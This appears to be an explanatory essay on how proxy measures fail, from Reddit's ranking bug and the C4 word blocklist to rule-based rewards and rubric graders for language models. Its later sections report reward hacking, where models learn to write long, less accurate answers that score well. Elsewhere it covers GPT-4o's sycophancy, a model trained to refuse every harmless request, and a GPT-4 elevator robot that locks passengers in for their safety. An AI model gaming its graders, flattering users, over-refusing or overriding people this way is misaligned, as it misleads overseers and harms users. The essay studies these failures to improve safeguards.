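The fix was slower and less complete than the one for GPT-4o. OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. OpenAI thinks the habit spread because later training reused some of the models' own answers as examples. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, then removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause. That model mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4,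 although it never had a Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress the mentions in Codex.

Filtering training data by word can also remove good examples. OpenAI's search identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A filter that removed every example mentioning frogs would have discarded the legitimate ones too, and probably nobody would have noticed.

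### Whether hand-built proxies fail loudly

One argument for hand-built proxies is that their failures are easy to notice. If a mistyped threshold makes a spam filter block every message, people complain within the hour, and an engineer can find the typo. A learned proxy is more likely to keep giving plausible scores that are slightly wrong.

Crashes and absurd results come to light when users report them, provided that someone at the company is listening. An adult-content filter on Apple's iPhones blocked web searches containing the word "Asian", including "Asian food", and showed an error message instead. The developer Steven Shen reported the fault to Apple in December 2019 but got no reply, according to The Independent. In early 2021, AppleInsider reported a fix in the test version of iOS 14.5.

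A rule that leaves something out usually fails silently, because the cases it misses aren't counted. The math checkers produced no error messages when they rejected correct answers, and only a separate set of judgments revealed how many they had missed.

Reddit's "hot" ranking shows how long such a failure can last. The ranking orders the posts on the site's front page and in each subreddit. Reddit had published the code, and the formula was short:

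score = log₁₀(max(|s|, 1)) + sign × t / 45,000.

Here s is a post's upvotes minus its downvotes, and sign is 1 if s is positive, −1 if negative and 0 if zero. The time t is the number of seconds between a fixed date in December 2005 and the post's submission. Dividing t by 45,000 means being 12.5 hours newer is worth as much as having ten times the net votes.

The sign is in the wrong place. It should multiply the logarithm, so that downvotes lower a post's score a little. Instead it multiplies the time, so a post with more downvotes than upvotes gets an enormous penalty for being new. The programmer Ian Greenleaf Young gave the example of a year-old post with two upvotes and a new one with two downvotes. In December 2013, their scores would have been roughly:

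| | Year-old post, two upvotes | New post, two downvotes |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula | 4,910 | −5,610 |
| Corrected formula | 4,910 | 5,610 |

Jonathan Rochkind, a systems librarian, reported the mistake in May 2012 and posted a corrected version, *reddit 'hot' algorithm, in ruby, with typo fixed* (2012). Young reported it again in 2013. Reddit told them that the formula worked this way by design, as Alfonso recounts in *Is this voting quirk Reddit’s worst flaw or its greatest strength?* Young also tested it in quiet subreddits. International Business Times reported that a post that got a negative reaction at the start vanished from the subreddit's front page and didn't come back even when Young removed the downvote.

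Business Insider's *Two Programmers Claim Reddit's Voting Algorithm Is Flawed* quotes an apparent Reddit administrator, who argued that posts with negative scores wouldn't reach the front page anyway and that the page of new posts ignores the formula, so what happens below zero is "pretty moot". This defense is reasonable for a busy subreddit, where hundreds of better-liked posts compete for the front page, but it fails for a quiet one whose front page contains month-old posts. There, the corrected formula would rank a new post with two downvotes above the old ones.

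The mistake also made it easy to suppress posts. A founder of the meme site Quickmeme allegedly used automated accounts for months to downvote posts that linked to competitors, making those posts effectively disappear. Reddit banned Quickmeme after volunteer moderators investigated.

*Deriving the Reddit Formula* (Miller, 2015) gives the formula with the sign in the right place and mentions a recent change. If that change was the correction, the fault lasted about three years after Rochkind's report. Outsiders had found the exact cause by reading the code, and the fix was tiny, but Reddit apparently had no measure of the harm. A buried post stops collecting votes, so in the records it looks like a post that nobody wanted.

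### A blocklist that removed ordinary pages

People can count what a rule removes if someone keeps the rejected items. C4, a collection of web pages that researchers have used to train language models, left out every page that contained a word on a list of "bad" words. *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* explains that Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, made the list to filter its autocomplete and recommendations, asking of each word, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That is a sensible test for autocomplete, where a missing suggestion does little harm, but a much weaker test of whether a whole page containing the word is worth reading.

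*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) compares C4 with a version built without the list. The researchers sorted 100,000 of the excluded pages by topic. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law and politics. In a sample they read, the researchers judged 22% of the excluded pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" to be inoffensive or not sexual.

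A program also estimated the dialect of each page. The list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The program was trained on tweets, so it may have misjudged many web pages, but the gap is very large.

After filtering, African American English made up only 0.07% of C4. The removal rates imply that its share would have been about 0.11% without the word list, so the list caused only a small part of its rarity. Someone who looked only at the filtered collection could have seen that the dialect was rare, but not that the list had cut its share by more than a third.

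### When the cause is known but the fix is hard

Meta removed posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed" to refer to anyone on its list of dangerous people, such as terrorists. It treated every such use as praise, even though the word, often translated as "martyr", has several meanings. Meta told the Oversight Board that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

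The cause was clearly one word, "shaheed", in one policy. According to NDTV, Meta began reconsidering the rule in 2020 but couldn't agree internally, and later asked the Board for advice. The Board recommended allowing the word unless a post broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence. Jewish Insider's *Meta to end ban of word ‘shaheed’ after year-long review* (2024) reported in July that Meta would end the blanket ban.

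The delay probably had little to do with the proxy being hand-built. Allowing the word restores news reports and expressions of grief, but also some real praise of terrorists, and people at Meta had to decide how much of that praise to accept in order to restore the rest. A classifier might separate the uses better, but someone would still have to choose its threshold. Facebook could easily have changed the weight it gave angry reactions, yet that weight promoted bad posts for three years.

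### Methods that work for both kinds of proxy

A company never uses a held-out measure to train or tune the system it checks. In the experiments with math verifiers, separate scores from GPT-4o fell while the rewards rose, which exposed the reward hacking. Facebook's internal metrics similarly helped reveal the demotion bug. Gizmodo quotes the company as saying it detected inconsistencies in demotion on five occasions, along with small, temporary increases in those metrics.

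A sycophancy test would have been a suitable measure for the GPT-4o update. OpenAI could have asked the model the same questions with and without a user's mistaken opinion, and counted how often the opinion changed the answer. But this approach only works when somebody thinks to test for the failure, which nobody would have done with goblins.

A held-out measure also loses value if a company keeps using it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and chance moves each one's test score by about a point. On average, the highest score will then be nearly two points too high. OpenAI said after the rollback that it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. This seems right, but OpenAI should keep some of the test questions out of that process to check whether the test still works.

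People can also review a random sample of items, including those the proxy rejected. The researchers found harmless pages among those excluded from C4 this way, and C4's makers could have done the same in an afternoon. Reddit could have shown a few buried posts to readers and seen whether they collected upvotes. Random review is poor at finding rare failures, though. A reviewer who reads 300 items has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one item in 100, but would need to read about 30,000 for the same chance if the fault affects one in 10,000. Random review would therefore catch few of the errors on unusual queries that Google's search team feared.

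The reviewer must also recognize the fault. A single mention of a goblin can seem charming, and one flattering answer may just seem friendly. The testers who found GPT-4o slightly off had spent a lot of time talking to it, which probably made the pattern easier to see.

Reviewers find more faults per hour if they read the cases on which two unlike proxies disagree. For example, they could run a word list and a learned classifier on the same web pages, then read the pages that only the list would remove. With C4, these would have included many of the medical and legal pages. Miller points out that Reddit's hot formula uses only the difference between upvotes and downvotes, so a post with 1,000 upvotes and 800 downvotes ranks above one of the same age with 150 upvotes and no downvotes. Comparing the formula's ranking with one based on the share of votes that were positive would have exposed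 this omission.

Comparing two proxies helps reveal failures only if they tend to make different mistakes. OpenAI's A/B test and its new reward both depended on what users liked in the moment, so they agreed. The primary reward signal might have been a better comparison. If it really had been limiting sycophancy, it should have scored the flattering answers lower, and a fall in its scores during training would have been a warning.

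In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a few people and watches what happens before giving it to more. OpenAI's A/B test was such a stage, but the company then expanded the release to everyone in two days. Releasing the version to 1% of users for a week would have exposed roughly five million people instead of 500 million, and complaints about flattery would probably still have appeared. OpenAI has since proposed an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early and comment on them.

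Staged releases can catch surprises if the company compares the new version's output with the old one's. A program could list the words whose use had risen most since the previous model, and "goblin" might well have stood out even if no one was looking for it. But a staged release would probably have missed Facebook's demotion bug, which seems to have done little harm until two years after it entered the code.

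Appeals take a company the least effort to collect, because the people affected find the mistakes. They work well for mistaken removals, but only if the company connects them to the cause. Users kept winning appeals over the Colombian police cartoon while the image stayed on Meta's list. Meta has since described an "appeals circuit breaker", which stops enforcement against a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals, until someone reviews the entry again. This would have caught the cartoon early. Some teams at Meta already had the feature, and the company expected more to adopt it.

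The Oversight Board also objected that Meta didn't measure the accuracy of its image lists separately for each policy, and asked Meta to publish the lists' error rates. Meta declined, saying that figures for individual lists could confuse people and that later steps may correct an early mistake. The second point is fair in general, but the later step in this case was the appeals, which corrected the posts but not the list.

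Appeals don't help when people don't know a proxy has affected them. The owner of a medical website had no way to learn that C4 had excluded it, and a Reddit user whose post sank after two downvotes would probably have concluded that nobody liked it. People who enjoyed ChatGPT's flattery had no reason to complain, and many pressed the thumbs-up button.

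## Written rules applied by a language model

When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, its published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests behind the launch decision checked for it. A company can close that kind of gap by having a language model, called a grader, check answers against written guidelines. People write the criteria, the grader judges whether an answer meets each one, and a simple formula adds up the judgments. Developers now widely use this method to train models and moderate content. People can read the criteria, but they can't readily see how the grader reaches its judgments, because it is a learned model.

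### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

Safety training needs detailed instructions. A company may want its model to give a one-sentence refusal when asked how to build a bomb, respond warmly to someone who mentions suicide, and answer a programmer who asks how to "kill" a process. Annotators fill any gap in the instructions with their own judgment. In one OpenAI experiment, some annotators favored answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which was no use to people in other countries.

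Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, replaced most of this human labeling with a language model that grades answers. Anthropic's earlier Constitutional AI also used a language model as a judge, but asked it broad questions, such as which of two answers was less harmful. Mu and colleagues instead wrote 21 narrow true-or-false statements about an answer, called propositions, such as "contains a short apology". OpenAI says in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it has used the method since it launched GPT-4.

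OpenAI's policy first sorts requests by the response they should get: a brief refusal, a sympathetic refusal (for self-harm), or a full answer. This determines which propositions are good. An apology belongs in a refusal, for instance, but a refusal is a fault if the request was harmless. The grader reads the request, the answer and one proposition, and outputs "yes" or "no". The probability it gives to "yes" becomes one term in a sum:

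total reward = reward model score + w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

Here p is the probability that a proposition is true and w is its weight. The reward model is an ordinary one, trained on human judgments of helpfulness alone. For brief refusals, the sum has 20 terms. Fifteen are for propositions, and the other five are for the probabilities of overall grades, such as "ideal", which a program calculates from the propositions.

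A program also fits the weights. For each of about 6,700 requests, a language model wrote four answers of different quality, and the rules determined their correct order. If answer A should beat answer B, the program tries to reduce the hinge loss:

loss = max(0, 1 + total(B) − total(A)).

The loss is zero once A leads by at least 1, so well-separated pairs have no further effect. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

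Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, and the sum has only four propositions. (The weights and scores here are made up.)

| Answer | Reward model | Apology (× 1) | Refuses (× 2) | Judgmental (× −2) | Forbidden content (× −4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | 0.2 | 0.9 → 0.9 | 1.0 → 2.0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 3.1 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.4 | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0.9 → 1.8 | 0.8 → −1.6 | 0 → 0 | 1.5 |
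| Instructions | 1.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0.9 → −3.6 | −2.1 |

The reward model alone would rank the instructions first, because it learned only what is helpful. With the rules added, the short refusal ranks first. It scores 1.6 more than the lecture, so the loss for that pair is zero. If the weight on "judgmental" were only −0.5, the lecture would score 2.7 and the loss for the pair would be 0.6, so the program would make the weight more negative. An engineer can see from the table that the lecture lost 1.6 points for being judgmental, but not why the grader put the probability of "judgmental" at 0.8.

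### How the rules compared with human data

Mu and colleagues compared a model trained with these rules to one trained on human safety data and one trained only to be helpful. The table gives the percentage of each model's answers that people judged free of forbidden content, and the percentage of harmless requests that each model did not refuse.

| Training | Safe | Did not over-refuse |
|---|---|---|
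| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 |
| Human safety data | 100 | 84.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 |

The evaluators were researchers on the team. They didn't know which model had written each answer, which guards against favoritism. However, they were extremely familiar with the policy, and outsiders might have drawn the line between safe and unsafe elsewhere. They labeled only 70 of the 353 requests as needing a brief refusal.

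A larger test used 790 unsafe requests from real conversations. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, rated 95.2% of the rule-trained model's answers as safe, compared with 98.8% for the model trained on human data and 85.7% for the one trained only for helpfulness. The rule-trained model therefore gave about four times as many unsafe answers as the model trained on human data, but it needlessly refused far fewer requests. That balance is good for many chatbots, though perhaps not for requests where one bad answer could be catastrophic.

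The team also had to correct the human data before the comparison. The first model trained on it refused every harmless request in the evaluation set, and so got a perfect score for safety. The team had told annotators to collect varied answers but hadn't said how often a harmless request should come with a refusal marked as bad, so the data contained three times as many refusals marked as good as marked as bad. Safety examples made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, yet this imbalance was enough to make the reward for refusing almost as high as the reward for helping. The team discovered the problem only after reinforcement learning had finished, and fixed it by adding a refusal marked as bad for every harmless request. A rule that penalizes refusing harmless requests avoids this problem, because it applies directly to each answer the model gives in training.

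The rules needed much less human labeling. The researchers labeled 518 answers and used them to improve the grader's instructions. A model trained on an equally small amount of human data did slightly worse on both safety and over-refusal.

The method needs a capable grader. Across four models, from smallest to largest, average accuracy on the propositions was 44%, 68%, 75% and 94%, so the smallest did worse than chance. On the proposition that an answer adds content beyond a brief refusal, the four scored 92%, 8%, 10% and 89%. The two middle models were wrong so consistently that reversing their answers would have made them about as accurate as the largest. Reading the rule would not have revealed these differences, because its wording was much the same for all four models.

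### Rubrics for open-ended questions

Refusals suit this method because good ones are short and have recognizable parts. OpenAI acknowledges that rules for a good essay are harder to write. For open-ended tasks like that, researchers use rubrics, often with a separate list of criteria for each question.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models, guided by good reference answers, to write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric gives 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending about 150 units, 4 for explaining the reduced dose, 3 for showing the calculation,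 3 for using the patient's data and 2 for interpreting the blood test. It deducts a point for ignoring the risk of the full dose.

The usual reward is the points an answer earns divided by the points available. An answer might apply the formula, use the patient's data and interpret the blood test, but recommend all 780 units at once with no warning. It would earn 5 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 9 of the 22 points, which is a low score but still a lot of credit for dangerous advice.

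Training with rubrics worked better than training on a single mark from 1 to 10 that the same judge gave each answer. It improved results by as much as 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. In another experiment, a model trained on single marks scored 23.9%, and one trained on rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9%. But a model trained on single marks scored 31.7% when the judge could also see a reference answer, so much of the gain seems to come from showing the judge what a good answer looks like. HealthBench uses rubrics, which may also favor models trained on them. Gunjal and colleagues didn't compare rubrics with a reward model trained on human preferences.

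Their best results came from giving the judge the whole rubric and letting it choose an overall mark. The mark is then no longer a sum of points for each criterion, so nobody can tell how many points the answer lost for the wrong dose.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how rubrics have spread even to problems with checkable answers, where they can penalize bad reasoning that happens to reach the right result.

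### Moderation models that read a policy

A classifier like Perspective is trained on labels without being given the policy behind them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that take a written policy and a piece of text as input and return a verdict with their reasoning. A gaming forum could write a policy about posts that discuss cheating and start using it the same day. The forum could later change the policy by editing the document, whereas a trained classifier would need new labels and retraining.

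OpenAI built these models after using a similar one, Safety Reasoner, on its own products. When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with a strict policy, then adjusts it as it learns the risks. Reading a policy for every item takes a lot of computing power, and in some launches safety reasoning used up to 16% of the total. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look.

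The models were far from perfect at applying policies. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested them on several policies at once and counted a response as correct only if the verdict on every policy was right. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was correct 46.3% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5, a much bigger model. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better.

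A test on the social network Bluesky shows how useful it can be to give a model the written policy. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labeled 1,000 random posts by hand and found that 2.7% broke the rules. Bluesky's own system, which combines a commercial classifier with human moderators, wrongly flagged no posts but caught only 12% of the violations. Google's Gemini 3.5, given the full policy, caught 67% with a precision of 55%, which means it found about 18 of the 27 bad posts and wrongly flagged about 15 good ones. With only 27 violations, the percentages are rough, but the difference in recall is very large.

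Models flagged far too many posts when they were given only the names and definitions of the labels. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags. Examples of past decisions worked about as well as rules for Gemini, but took about three times as much money and time.

More recent evidence favors classifiers when a platform can tolerate few false alarms. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud et al., 2026) describes a classifier from the AI company Reflection that scores a conversation for each of 14 kinds of harm without reading a policy. When each model could flag at most 5% of safe items, the classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests and the best policy-reading model caught 66.1%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which almost equaled the classifier when the models ran at their default settings, caught only 46.6% under this limit. The probabilities behind a reasoning model's verdicts cluster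 near 0 and 1, so raising the threshold discards many real violations along with the false alarms.

Reflection tested its own classifier on its own benchmark, using the policy it had trained the classifier to apply. A company with a different policy would have to retrain the classifier. A panel of language models supplied about 60,000 of the training labels by applying Reflection's written policy. The two approaches can therefore work together, with slow models labeling examples and a fast classifier learning from the labels.

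### How models game rubrics

A model trained with a rubric can learn to earn points without giving better answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models checked the grader's decisions. Early in the medical training, all three rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak grader had newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65%. With the strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

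The graders wrongly gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both.

A perfect grader would still reward bad answers if the rubric left something out. After the model's medical training with the strong grader, the three checking models preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they judged by the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of questions. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 9% was for avoiding a fault. This is understandable, since an expert can list the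 facts a good answer needs but not every way an answer might mislead.

Adding up the points also lets a model make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on detailed criteria like those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the patient. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

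The researchers then grouped the criteria, without rewording them, and awarded a group's points only if the answer met every criterion in the group. This recovered about a third of the loss. Making answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of it. The full method also cancels a group's points if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score.

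Language models judged the answers in both studies, so doctors might not agree with the judgments. The damage depends on the subject. For creative and other writing, judges that weren't given a rubric almost always preferred the rubric-trained model.

Developers have tried several other defenses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides some of the criteria at each step of training, so the model never optimizes for a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts.

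### A readable rule with an opaque reader

Written rules mainly let people see what the developer asked for, although they still can't read the model that applies the rules. Someone who reads OpenAI's propositions can object to the required apology without running any software, and an engineer can remove it by changing one rule. When an answer gets a strange score, people can also find the criterion responsible. A conventional reward model allows none of this. But people can't learn from the text of a rule what the grader will count as judgmental, what the developer forgot to ask for, or which criteria will matter most in training.

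X can check a predicted like against what the user did, but no later event shows whether a refusal was judgmental, so testing a grader's interpretation requires human judgments. The most direct test compares the grader's verdicts with people's on each criterion separately, as OpenAI did with its 518 answers. An average over all criteria could have hidden the proposition that two graders got backwards. *RubricEval* (2026) ran such a test and found that even widely used judges did poorly on hard cases. They did better when they judged one criterion at a time.

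Developers can also change the rule and see whether the verdict changes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of medical criteria without changing the answers. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Some unchanged verdicts may be right, because an answer that never mentions a drug fails both a criterion to recommend it and a criterion to advise against it. Larger judges would probably do better. Still, the low figures suggest that the criterion often had little effect on this judge's verdicts. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports a similar weakness in image moderation, where models often recognized risky pictures but didn't reliably follow a changed policy.

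Other changes should not affect the verdict. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on rating scales while keeping the description of each level, and found that judges' scores depended partly on the numbers. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a verdict on one criterion can depend on which other criteria the judge considers at the same time.

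Two easier checks are less reliable. A developer can read the grader's explanation, but OpenAI warns that its moderation models' reasoning can misstate the policy they are applying. In the Bluesky test, two models were asked to name the rules behind their verdicts, and each cited only about half of the policy's 177 rules. This doesn't show whether they ignored the other rules or didn't need them. The developer can also ask a second judge, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that different judges tend to make the same mistakes.

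Sometimes the rule itself is unclear. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues asked GPT-4 to play an elevator robot bound by Isaac Asimov's laws, the first of which forbids letting humans come to harm. When the model heard that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, it locked two passengers in the elevator for their own safety. The researchers propose giving a rule to several models and rewriting it if they disagree about what it requires. This made the models' judgments more consistent across 5,000 scenarios, though models can agree on a reading that the rule's author never intended.

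To find missing criteria, a developer needs a held-out measure, such as regular judgments made without the rubric. *PReMISE* (2026) searches more aggressively by having an attacker read the rubric and try to write answers that score highly but violate its intent. The developer learns what to add to the rubric from each answer that succeeds.

A criterion's weight can be a misleading guide to its effect on training. A criterion worth 5 points has little effect if the model can't meet it, while one worth 2 points has a large effect if it is easy to meet. Mu and colleagues checked their weights by counting how often the total reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one. With the largest grader, this happened in 0.3% of comparisons for brief refusals and 1.5% for harmless requests. In their experiments, setting the weights by hand generally led to more needless refusals than fitting them.

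*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases to test what its medical rubrics rewarded. Naming one more specific item, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about the size of the change from rewording an answer. Anyone who ran this test before training could have predicted that the model would learn to write long lists.
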